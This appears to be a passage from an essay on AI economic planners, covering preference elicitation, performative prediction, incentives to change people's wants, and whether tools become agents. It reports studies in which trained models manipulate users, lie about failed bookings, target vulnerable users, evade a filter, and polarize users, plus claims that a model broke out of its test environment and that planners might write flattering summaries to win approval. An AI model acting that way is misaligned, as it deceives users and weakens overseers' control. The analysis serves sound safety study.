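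Language models played the users or students in both experiments. They also played the bidders in an auction experiment, *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025), where the best design needed a fifth as many questions as a classical method. Using simulated people is reasonable for comparing methods, but a simulated student's wants are written down before the interview starts, and a real person's may be less settled.

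In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company's AI model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then traded real belongings on the employees' behalf for a week, without consulting them again, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One participant acquired a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, but participants were broadly satisfied, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

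The snowboard is an example of a fact that anyone could have stated if asked. A less obvious problem appeared when Anthropic ran parallel versions of the market and secretly gave some participants a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average, but people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. A planner that judged its interviews by whether people were satisfied could therefore miss a loss like this.

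A language model's guesses can reduce the number of people a planner needs to interview, but somebody still has to interview enough of them to find out where the guesses fail. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) finds that such guesses are useful for some survey questions and nearly useless for others, and that it is difficult to tell which in advance. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that the values models give also depend on the wording of the question and the choice of model. It recommends checking them against human judgements, though it notes that people are inconsistent too.

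### Who has to run the trials?

The case for trying the new good doesn't depend on who chooses the trial, because the household gains 8.1 and gives up 1.2 whether an optimizer, a ministry or a coin toss picked it. This is the best reply to the claim that a planner needs inquiry of its own, because we can accept that somebody must experiment and still deny that it must be the optimizer.

A census could ask everyone the same questions on fixed dates. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, studies how a planner can learn one particular thing about a person's ranking of products, using questions fixed in advance. Each question offers a set of options, and the planner records which one the person picks. A single question offering every product and the option of taking nothing is enough to find the person's favourite. To find out which products the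 person would accept at all, the planner must offer each one separately against taking nothing. Kumar shows which facts about a person's ranking such questions can reveal without revealing anything else, and gives the shortest list of questions for each. A formula can therefore choose the questions once somebody has decided what the planner needs to know.

An auction can adapt to people's answers without a central system that interviews them. In the design by Huang and colleagues, the auctioneer computes prices and an allocation from the current bids and can't talk to the bidders. Each bidder has a separate AI proxy that asks them questions and updates their bid if they are unhappy with the offer. The proxies do the inquiry, but each one learns about a single person and none of them decides the allocation.

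Random variation can even replace judgement about what to test. *An Online Learning Approach to Buying and Selling Demand Response* (2017) simulates a company that pays its customers to use less electricity. When the company always offered the price that looked best at the time, the price soon settled far from the right one, and the company's estimates of demand stayed wrong. When it added small random changes to the price, the estimates converged on the true values. A planning office could use a random number generator in the same way and give the optimizer only the results.

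Finally, a separate institute could run trials on small samples, as medical researchers do. If it tried the new good on one household in a hundred, the average cost would fall from 1.2 to 0.012 per household, and everyone could benefit from the result. The institute would not need to choose its trials very carefully. Even testing a good with only a 1 in 100 chance of being worth 8 would have an expected benefit about nine times its cost, as long as households had similar tastes.

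This reply seriously weakens the argument that a planner with an adequate objective must be an agent. Even if steps 1 and 2 of that argument are true, the optimizer could still be a calculator that receives new data from somebody else.

### What is lost without adaptation

A planner can need far more questions if it fixes them all in advance. To learn a person's complete ranking of 20 products this way, it has to ask about all 190 pairs, whereas 62 comparisons are enough if each question can depend on the earlier answers. For a million products, it would need about 500 billion questions fixed in advance, or about 20 million that depend on earlier answers.

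Most of that saving doesn't require an agent, because a simple sorting rule can choose the next comparison. Statistical rules can choose survey questions in the same way. *VISTA* (2026) describes one that picks whichever question would reveal most about the answers the researchers care about, and stops when the best remaining question would reveal little. A census office could use such a rule without knowing anything about the plan.

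Tailoring questions to each person may not help much either. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. Participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, and another model predicted their answers from the transcripts. It was right 40.0 per cent of the time, compared with 39.2 per cent with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer did slightly better, at 40.7 per cent. Among the 26 people who answered both tailored and fixed follow-up questions, predictions were right 40.2 per cent of the time using the tailored questions and 39.4 per cent using the fixed ones, a difference well within chance.

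But the interviewer chose its follow-ups to explore unclear or revealing parts of a person's character, not to settle the 25 dilemmas. Su and colleagues had an AI auditor examine errors, and in 85 per cent of those it found nothing in the transcript that would have distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. REVOIR, which chose questions for their effect on a particular decision, did much better, though with simulated users. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but they suggest that adapting the questions to the decision matters more than adapting them to the person.

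The questions a planner needs answered keep changing as its decisions change. In the bread-and-coats economy, suppose a census finds that the weight on coats is between 3.5 and 5.5, which is precise enough to choose 60 bread and 20 coats. Then somebody finds a way to make a coat with 1.4 units of labour instead of 2. The best plan is now 30 bread and 50 coats if the weight is below 4.2, but about 71 coats and no bread if it is above 4.2. Anyone who could see the new calculation would know to ask whether the weight is above 4.2, but the next census might be years away.

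Delaying a trial also causes a loss. In the example with the new good, the expected loss is 0.9 for each period the institute waits. That may be tolerable for a heater, but not for a vaccine in an epidemic.

Combinations of products are even harder to test. A thousand new products make 499,500 pairs, far too many for an institute to try. It could ask the optimizer to rank the untested pairs by how much testing them would change the plan, and the optimizer could calculate this from the data it already had. But if the institute just ran the top-ranked trials every month, the optimizer would be choosing the experiments.

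## When would a planner gain by changing what people want?

An institute that lends heaters to one household in a hundred learns what people want after they have lived with a heater. Surveys and sales records also capture people's wants after earlier plans have affected them. If the planner's score depends on wants measured after the plan takes effect, the score can rise because people get more of what they want or because their wants have shifted toward what the plan provides.

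### Three plans

Suppose a planner can choose between three plans. Plan A makes the goods people already ask for. Plan B includes a campaign that leads people to want goods that take fewer resources to make. Plan C pays for an education that few people would choose now but that they later endorse.

| Plan | Score by present wants | Score by later wants |
|---|---|---|
| A: the goods people ask for | 7 | 7 |
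| B: a campaign for cheaper tastes | 4 | 9 |
| C: an education people later endorse | 3 | 9 |

If the planner scores plans by later wants, the campaign (B) and the education (C) tie at 9, so it has no reason to prefer the education. If it scores them by present wants, it chooses A and ranks C last. Averaging the two scores doesn't help either, because B does at least as well as C on both measures, so C can never beat B. With equal weights, A scores 7, B 6.5 and C 6. B overtakes A if present wants get less than 40 per cent of the weight.

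The numbers don't include whatever makes the education better than the campaign. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show how general this problem is. Changing only the story in an example, while keeping the mathematics the same, can make influence that looked sinister look welcome. They suggest that a richer model could include what people think of the change in their own wants. That might distinguish B from C, but a campaign that can change people's tastes might also change their opinion of the campaign.

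### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a system that only makes forecasts can make them more accurate by changing people. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Their biased-coin example also works with coats. Suppose the planner stocks the shops in cold towns according to its forecast of how many households will take a coat. If the forecast were 50 per cent, 70 per cent of households would take one. Fuller shelves tempt more people, so each extra 10 points on the forecast leads another 2 per cent of households to take a coat. Warm towns are the mirror image, with 30 per cent instead of 70.

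If the planner forecasts that 70 per cent of households in the cold towns will take coats, 74 per cent do. It retrains on that figure and forecasts 74, and then 74.8 per cent take them. After a few more rounds the forecast settles at 75 per cent, which is exactly the share of households that take coats.

But the planner can reduce its error by forecasting 83 per cent instead of 75. About 77 per cent of households then take coats. The forecast is now more than 6 points too high, but the households have become more alike and therefore easier to predict. With the matching change in warm towns, the average squared error for a single household falls by about 2 per cent.

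Retraining doesn't find the forecast of 83, because each round takes people's latest behaviour as given. To find it, a system has to compare how well each forecast would do after people reacted to it. Both methods change how many people take coats, but only the second counts as influence, because the system using it chooses a forecast partly for that effect.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable forecast if people react mildly enough to the forecasts and the measure of error is smooth and sufficiently curved. Under similar conditions, the stable forecast is also close to the one with the smallest error. A later survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes several extensions, including one to generative models that train partly on their own output. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) obtains related results for language models. This is fairly good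 news for a planner that only refits its forecasts each year, although a stable forecast may not benefit anyone.

Sometimes people want a forecast to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, distinguishes wanting a forecast to be accurate from wanting it to steer events, and gives the example of predicting an illness in time to prevent it. A planner may likewise warn of a coal shortage so that households save coal and the shortage does not happen.

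### Selection without foresight

A system can also start influencing people without looking ahead, if somebody keeps the versions that get the best results. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrates this with a small game. In each round, a program either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its score in that round by half a point but raises its score in the next round by one point.

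A planner faces the same choice if a campaign to make people want cheaper things lowers this year's score by half a point and raises next year's by one point. A program that maximizes only the current year's score never runs the campaign. When Krueger and colleagues trained such programs in the ordinary way, they almost always behaved like this.

They then trained many programs side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each program still learned only from its current score. But a program that had been cooperating had a higher score when the programs were compared, so it was less likely to be replaced. With large populations, cooperation often became dominant.

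A further test used a standard learning method that ignored the future and did not select between programs. In three of five runs, the program still ended up cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It tended to repeat its last move, so its cooperative moves usually followed other cooperative moves, and it credited each one with the benefit of the one before.

A ministry could easily set up such a selection process for planners by accident. Suppose it tries twenty shortsighted planning programs in twenty regions, and each year replaces the four with the lowest public satisfaction with copies of the four with the highest. If one program's plans happen to lower people's expectations, its region will look well planned the following year, and the ministry will copy the program even though nobody designed it to influence people.

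Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose users grew more interested in the topics it showed them and used it more if they liked its choices. With selection among 20 recommenders, accuracy improved faster and users' interests moved further from where they began. At the same accuracy, selection shifted interests more than ordinary training did if accuracy was above 60 per cent, but less if it was below. So weak systems may give little warning of what stronger ones will do, though the simulation assumed that exposure creates interest, which guaranteed some shift.

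### Looking several steps ahead

A system with foresight can find such strategies more directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give two conditions for an incentive to change people's opinions. There must be a causal path from the recommendation through the user's opinions to the score, and changing the opinions must raise the expected score. An optimizer with fixed weights fails the first condition, but a planner that learns its weights from people after they have seen its plan meets it and may also meet the second.

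In their simulation, a program recommended 30 political articles in a row to one of five kinds of user, and scored a point for each click. A strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side raised users' chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to 75 per cent. The program used Q-learning, a method that estimates how much each choice will add to the total score, including points scored later.

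For left-wing users, the program spent about the first quarter of the session testing their leanings. It then mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more left-wing. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles and collected the clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists didn't become more polarized in this simulation, and the program mostly gave them what they already liked.

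Inquiry clearly led to influence here, since the program used what it had learned about each user to decide which way to push them. But a much simpler method did about as well. It recommended at random for the first third of the session, then kept to whichever source had earned the most clicks. Polarizing users therefore gained the program very little, yet it learned to polarize them each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. Designers can't assume that a planner will leave people's wants alone just because it would gain little by changing them.

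Carroll and colleagues work out how far ahead a system must look before it gains by influencing people. In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it converts him, and he rates each later one at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two steps and positive over any longer period. If it instead scores everything by the wants Bob ends up with, it gains from converting him after a single step, because the converted Bob rates even the first exposure at +100.

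They also prove a more general result for a simple setting where a person can move from one set of wants to another but not back. If the system's best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, influencing the person to change becomes optimal over a long enough horizon, however much it lowers the score at first.

A planner can gain by changing what people want if it plans far enough ahead for the later gains to exceed the initial loss. Suppose plan A scores 7 every year, while plan B, which includes a campaign to change what people want, scores 4 in the first year and 9 a year afterwards. Plan A leads by 14 to 13 over two years, but plan B leads by 22 to 21 over three. Few investment plans cover less than three years.

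Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used a simulation to measure the effect of a longer horizon. The simulated users were more predictable, and so easier to keep engaged, when they had certain tastes. One recommender maximized engagement at each step, and another maximized the total over the whole session. A third also looked ahead, but it was rewarded in training for choices that would suit the users' initial wants and the wants they would have developed under random recommendations.

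| Recommender | Engagement by users' wants at the time | By initial wants | By wants under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortsighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with the extra terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Looking ahead raised engagement by about 30 per cent, but users would have rated the result much lower by what they originally wanted. The third recommender did well in the last two columns partly because its training objective included both. The more informative result is that it got about 30 per cent less engagement than the long-horizon recommender.

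### Language models and thumbs up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether a language model would learn to influence the people who rate it. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talk to simulated users who rated its replies. They then adjusted the model towards replies that got a thumbs up and away from those that got a thumbs down, and repeated the process several times.

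The model learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who liked such encouragement. When a booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had gone through. The model didn't need a long horizon to learn this behavior, because the training accounted for only the next one or two turns. Attempts to train over as many as ten turns didn't increase the harm because the training was too unstable.

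At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. When Williams and colleagues cut the share of these users in the therapy conversations to 2 per cent, the model learned to recognize them from clues in their background and behaved badly only with them. In a country of 100 million people, a planner could mistreat 2 million in this way while average satisfaction looked excellent.

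Obvious safeguards had limited success. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the first model then learned to talk users out of booking. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did not change. The researchers found similar harm in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. However, all the models tested are small and old by current standards, and no real users took part.

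More recent work focuses more on what happens to people over time. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalized language models, cites 2026 studies in which AI reduced people's prosocial intentions in conflicts and made them less satisfied with human interaction. These findings show that AI systems affect people, but a system can have such effects even if its training never rewarded them.

*Position* (2026) describes one way training could reward them. The usual training data records which of two responses a person preferred within a single session, and this favours agreement and reassurance even when they leave the user worse off later. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) makes a similar criticism and proposes adding long-run measures to training, such as signs that users are losing skills. This could help with flattery, but the result depends heavily on which measure developers choose.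 If they reward a model for how satisfied users say they are after a year of using it, they are scoring it by the users' later wants, and it could score well by changing those wants.

### Fixing the wants in advance

The simplest remedy is to score every plan by the wants people have before it starts. Plan B then scores 4 and loses to plan A. The drawback for a planner that builds factories is that the objective goes out of date. If the weight on coats rises from 4 to 7 during construction, the factories will have been designed for a mix of bread and coats that is no longer the best one.

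Kasirzadeh and Evans raise the same problem for recommenders. A recommender that held wants fixed would keep offering little political content to someone who had independently become interested in politics. Holding wants fixed also rules out plan C and anything else people would need to experience before they valued it.

Judging a plan by people's original wants doesn't always protect them from influence either. Carroll and colleagues describe a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life. An AI that scores everything by his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there. Similarly, a planner could build everyone the remote country houses they ask for today and still count this as a success after they came to hate living there.

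The planners could update the weights each year but have the program treat the current weights as permanent in every calculation. The program would then gain nothing from a campaign to change what people want, because no calculation would include the campaign's effect on the weights. This is a serious weakness in the argument that inquiring into people's wants makes it worthwhile to influence them, because a planner can learn about new wants every year and still have no incentive to change them.

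That arrangement has drawbacks too. The program would start projects that suited this year's weights and abandon them when the weights changed. The ministry also couldn't choose between versions of the program by how satisfied people were afterwards, since that selection could bring back the incentive to change what people want. And if an earlier plan had already changed people's wants, the new weights would reflect that change.

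### Leaving out the effects on wants

A planner with fixed weights ignores changes in what people want, even those anyone could foresee, such as an ageing town needing fewer nurseries. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method that could include them. The designers choose a default course of action and forecast how people's wants would develop under it. They then score every plan by those wants, not by the wants the plan would produce. The effect of the town's ageing would count because it would happen anyway, but the effect of a campaign to change what people want would not.

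They illustrate the method with a program that earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person beside a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary program pushes the person into the river. Their program takes the long way, because it scores the short way as if the person were still standing there. But if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way, so it can still respond to changes that it had no incentive to cause.

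The planner's choice depends heavily on the default. Suppose the default is roads in the town whose residents will come to prefer whichever they get, roads or tramlines. The method then scores both options by the wants of people who are used to roads, so the planner builds roads. It would build tramlines if those were the default, so whoever chooses the default effectively chooses the transport. In the recommender experiment, Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations to approximate what would happen without the system. The same approach would work badly for an economy, because a random plan would leave whole towns without bread, and the wants people developed under it would be a poor guide for planning.

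Long plans add another problem because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, experiments alone can't identify the effects their method needs beyond a single step. A trial could show how people feel about coal after ten years near a new power station, but not how they would feel if the station had changed their town in the same ways without changing their tastes. To estimate that, the planner would need a model of how tastes form and would have to trust the model's assumptions.

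Even if the method removes the incentive completely, people's wants may still change as a side effect. When Farquhar and colleagues tried it in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, users' interests still drifted, though more slowly, and accuracy barely fell. Random recommendations also caused some drift. An economic plan affects where people live and what work they do, so its side effects on their wants could be much larger than those of a news feed.

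Another approach is to limit the change itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing people's wants with the path they would have followed under a baseline, and capping both the shift in any one step and the total. This would restrain a planner without anyone having to decide which changes are bad. But if the education in plan C moves people's wants as far as the campaign in plan B, a cap that stops the campaign will stop the education too. Even a single railway might change people's wants enough over 40 years to reach the cap on the total.

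The strictest rule considered by Carroll and colleagues accepts a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of wants people might come to have. If doing nothing scores 5 by present wants, the campaign and the education both fail, with 4 and 3. The rule protects people well, but a single possible set of wants can rule out almost any large investment, and it is hard to say what doing nothing would mean for a planner that already supplies everyone's food.

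### Looking less far ahead

A shorter horizon can remove the gain from slow kinds of influence, such as the campaign that produces a gain only from its third year, but it also removes the gain from slow investments. Suppose a dam lowers the score by 1 point a year for five years and then raises it by 2 points a year. The planner must look at least eight years ahead for the dam to be worth building, and a horizon that long also makes the campaign worthwhile.

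Some influence raises the planner's score within a single period. For example, a leaflet praising bread raises it as soon as households answer the next survey. A short horizon can even create an incentive that a longer one would remove. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks now but reduces users' trust in a website later. They mention that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

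Rotating programs can keep each one shortsighted when selection would otherwise reward influence. Krueger and colleagues moved their programs between copies of the environment, so any benefit from one program's influence went to the next program to arrive. This nearly eliminated the problem in their small tests, with some exceptions, but it didn't work well in the news simulation. A ministry could rotate programs between regions, but it couldn't rotate a program that planned the whole country.

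Different parts of a planner could also look different distances ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest something similar for recommenders, in which the part that represents the user doesn't look ahead but the parts that represent other interests may. A planner could look decades ahead when choosing dams, treating the latest weights as permanent, and use fixed rules for everything it told households. It would sometimes build the wrong dam because people's wants had changed, but the next survey could reveal that mistake. If the planner had instead campaigned successfully to change what people wanted, the survey would show only that they were satisfied.

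## Does a system that only writes plans become an agent when they are obeyed?

A program that prints "60 bread, 20 coats" does not execute anything, because somebody else decides whether to bake. But if the bakeries always follow the plan, nobody may really be making that decision. Several writers argue that tools like this tend to lead to agents. Some claim that the program itself becomes an agent, some that its plans will call for agents, and some that competition will lead people to let it carry out its plans.

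### When review is only a cost

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in a 2014 essay, *Tools want to become agents*, that whatever its owner wants, a very capable tool's best plan will usually be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. This is because the best plan makes the best use of everything the owner has, including the tool. This need not be explicit in the plan, which might only require people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

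This can happen even in the bread-and-coats economy. Suppose the clerks who review each plan take up 5 units of labour that could otherwise make goods, and the list of options includes sending orders straight to the bakeries. Without the clerks, there are 105 units of labour for making goods instead of 100, and the best plan is 55 bread and 25 coats, which scores 265 instead of 260. The objective gives no value to review, so the optimizer will recommend dismissing the clerks, just as it would recommend a labour-saving oven.

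The program is still not an agent when it prints this plan, and it gains the power to carry out plans only if the ministry agrees. The original program couldn't have printed this plan, because its only options were bread and coats. One reader of Armstrong's essay objected similarly that Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells.

That is a good reply for a program with a short list of options, since its designers can leave direct orders off the list. It is much less reassuring for a planner that uses a language model to invent new techniques, because somebody would have to recognize every proposal that weakens review, including one that looks like a better accounting system.

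### Scoring the plan or the printout

In an earlier essay, *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong argued that a tool that searches for effective plans would also favor plans that nobody wants to stop, at least until it is too late. If a plan began by killing people one after another, those carrying it out would notice and stop, so the plan wouldn't achieve its goal and the tool wouldn't rank it first.

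Whether this follows depends on what the program scores. A comment in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion of Karnofsky's case for tools, points out that the program could estimate what would happen if people carried out a plan, or what would happen if the program printed it. Suppose the minister can refuse a plan, and that if he does, the old one continues and scores 200.

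| Printout | Score if people carry it out | Chance of approval | Expected score from printing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold plan, plain summary | 260 | 50% | 230 |
| Cautious plan, plain summary | 245 | 90% | 240.5 |
| Bold plan, flattering summary | 260 | 95% | 257 |

A program that assumes people will carry out the plan chooses the bold plan and has no reason to prefer either summary. A program that scores printouts chooses the flattering summary and so influences the minister, even though the minister still signs. The first program could rank the plan to kill Abdul highest, but that would at least warn people that the objective was wrong.

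Designers can therefore avoid the incentive that worried Armstrong by scoring plans as if people had already accepted them. But they could bring the incentive back by accident, for example by keeping whichever version of the program gets the most plans approved.

Either way, the minister still has to rely on a summary of 12 billion lines, and somebody must decide what makes a summary good. If the test is whether people later agree that it was accurate, a plan that changes their minds about the summary will do well. Armstrong thought the ability to summarize was "nearly the entirety of the problem".

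### Would an agent plan better?

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that an agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to only communicate, and that it can do better where acting helps. Gwern adds that a system learns faster if it can choose its own data, and can use its computing time better by choosing what to compute.

The argument is sound as a claim about scores, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. But a higher score is better for people only if the objective is adequate. In the earlier example, a planner that can run a campaign to change tastes scores 9 instead of 7 by people's later wants, though the campaign is worth only 4 by their present wants. An agent has more ways to raise its score, and some of them may be bad for people. Choosing which data to collect is also an advantage, but the optimizer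 doesn't have to do it, since a separate institute can run the trials.

Gwern argues on economic grounds that people will prefer agents because they want results, not advice. His history of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, shows how the human's role can shrink. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, players increasingly lost through human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

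The record since then supports the argument about demand better than the one about intelligence. One commenter in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a 2023 discussion, judged both Karnofsky and Gwern "fairly wrong", because AI had become far more general than Karnofsky's side expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". Developers then set out to build agents. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all promoted agents in 2025, that users wanted them and that investors were excited about them.

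The same supplement also claims that programs themselves become agents. It says that AIs tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, and mentions that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This is a concern for a planner built on a language model trained to complete long tasks, but much less so for a linear program, which has no training that could produce such behaviour.

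Competition may also be weaker for a national planner than for a trading firm, because no rival planner takes its customers if the plan is a day late. But a state still competes with other states, and Gwern describes a pressure on human oversight that doesn't depend on competition. The US Air Force struggled to recruit and keep enough people to oversee its drones, and he saw signs that the workload was reducing their control to a formality.

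### Harm without an agent

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the pseudonymous writer Veedrac worries about optimality rather than agents. In the essay's example, someone asks a language model for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model, which has no memory, wants or plans of its own, suggests buying them online. When asked for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts the model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code.

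A model may answer a question by proposing a program that runs copies of the model and keeps trying things. The program does nothing unless somebody runs it, but then the copies may begin to coordinate, and the whole arrangement starts to act like an agent. The model proposes such a program because its developers trained it to give good answers and this is a good answer to the question, not because it has a goal of becoming an agent.

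Veedrac then removes the agent from the story. People build the paperclip factory themselves and only ask the model for advice, which leads them to a technology that kills everyone. The story doesn't show that this is likely, since Veedrac chose what the model would discover. But an economic plan can clearly also do harm when people carry it out. If the objective gives coats the wrong weight and the plan leaves out bread as a result, people go without bread whether an AI or a thousand bakery managers carry it out.

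### Another kind of bureaucracy

Karnofsky replied that intelligence seems to involve listing and scoring possible actions before taking any. If programmers can separate those steps from execution, they can leave execution out. He accepted that somebody might build an agent anyway to gain power over rivals, but thought this called for security measures to stop them.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, go further and call it a "category error" to expect large models to grow into agents with their own motives. Henry Farrell is a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi is the statistician who wrote about Soviet planning. They compare language models to markets and bureaucracies, which also reduce a complicated society to summaries that people can use. Every summary loses information, and the loss can favour one group over another.

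One example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders needed standard grades so they could buy and sell grain without inspecting it. Grain elevator owners learned to mix good grain with worse until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how. A planner would have to sort millions of goods into categories like these, and people could lose out even if no machine were pursuing a goal.

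Farrell and Shalizi also recall that Chinese provinces under Mao exaggerated their harvests. The central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell and Shalizi suspect that AI could make such blind spots worse, because developers can train models to avoid subjects awkward for a government, as the Chinese model DeepSeek does with the Tiananmen Square massacre. They also mention the risk that officials with their own agendas could word their questions to get the answers they want.

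This usefully corrects stories in which all the danger comes from a machine with plans of its own. It is weaker as a forecast, because developers already build agents out of language models, whatever the models themselves resemble. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) made the same case against treating models as agents in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. In a passage quoted on the website oook.info, they write that intelligent agents can act on a changing world, revise their models of it and design new goals. A ministry does all of these through its staff, so even if a language model is like one part of a bureaucracy, the whole bureaucracy may still be an agent.

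### Would the plan change if its effects did?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a formal test. An agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. An existing thermostat also fails the test, because it would still switch the heater on in the cold if the heater started cooling the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that, so the thermostat together with its design process passes.

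The result therefore depends on where one draws the boundary. The next table applies the test to three versions of the bread-and-coats planner. The first has fixed data. In the second, an office updates the recipes and the figures for labour and energy. In the third, engineers retrain the planner to raise the score that households report after each plan.

| Change in the world | Fixed data | Updated data | Retrained on results |
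|---|---|---|---|
| A coat takes 1 unit of labour instead of 2 | 60 bread, 20 coats | 80 coats | 80 coats |
| The minister starts refusing plans with less than 70 bread | 60 bread, 20 coats | 60 bread, 20 coats | 70 bread, 10 coats |
| Leaflets start to change the wants people report | No leaflets | No leaflets | Leaflets, if they raise the score |

People want a planner to respond to a new way of making coats. Responding to the minister might be harmless too, but it could also lead the planner to write flattering summaries. An inspector therefore needs to know which effects the planner responds to, not only whether it passes the test. The inspector could find out by running a copy in a simulation and changing one effect at a time.

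A system that relies on fixed data can still exploit its influence on people. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to make recommender systems safer by having them maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. If developers fit that model to past behaviour, it may capture how earlier recommendations changed people, and the system will still exploit those changes. Similarly, suppose a planner's model of households is fitted to data from towns where some people received leaflets. The model may predict higher scores for plans with leaflets, and an optimizer using only that data will then choose a plan that includes them.

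### Checking 12 billion lines

Human approval can separate a plan from its execution only if the people approving it can tell a good plan from a bad one. If 10,000 officials each checked one line of the plan a minute for eight hours, they would check 4.8 million lines a day.

| Plan | Lines | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million goods, national totals only | 12 million | 2.5 days |
| The same goods in a thousand places | 12 billion | 2,500 days |

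The original 10,000 officials would need almost seven years without a day off to check the longer plan. To finish in one day, the ministry would need 25 million officials. If the original 10,000 had a five-day week, they could spend about an eighth of a second on each line.

They could instead check a random sample, which would reveal common errors but probably miss rare ones. In a day they could check 0.04 per cent of the longer plan. If one line in a thousand is bad, that sample will contain about 4,800 bad lines. If only ten lines in the whole plan are disastrous, the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 0.4 per cent.

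They could also check only the lines that have changed. If 1 per cent of the 12 billion changed since the last plan, checking them would take 25 days. But lines depend on one another. An official who insists on 25 coats instead of 20 also reduces the bread from 60 to 50, and in a real plan the correction could alter thousands of other lines that somebody has already approved. Some errors also don't show in any single line. An order for 50 coats looks sensible to an official who doesn't see that it leaves no bread.

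Faster computers make review look more wasteful. Gwern cites Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If computing a plan takes one day and checking it takes 2.5, an infinitely fast computer cuts the total from 3.5 days to 2.5, while dropping the check instead cuts it to one.

The best reply is to spread the work. Twelve billion lines shared among 100 million workers come to 120 lines each, or two hours at a minute per line. A baker can judge an order for flour better than an official in the capital can. Workers could tell whether their own orders made sense, though not whether the country was making the right things, and some would object just to get an easier target. The ministry would also have to let their refusals change the plan. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) similarly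 calls for people who work with an AI system to be able to verify that it works correctly.

### The planner and its ministry

Gwern's example of obedience is Google Maps, which only lists routes. So many drivers follow its routes that they become "appendages" of the program, and the traffic changes, sometimes for the worse. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) similarly calls language models "social actors" because the decisions people delegate to them add up and reshape the society in which later decisions are made. The term doesn't imply that the models have intentions. However large their effects, the route planner and its drivers would be an agent as defined here only if they pursued a goal together.

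*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) shows how two parts of a system can together pursue a goal that neither part has. It studies actor-critic systems, a common design in machine learning. The critic's only aim is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor's only aim is to choose the action the critic rates highest. The paper proves that, in a simple one-step case, the two together can be accurately described as a single agent that maximizes the reward.

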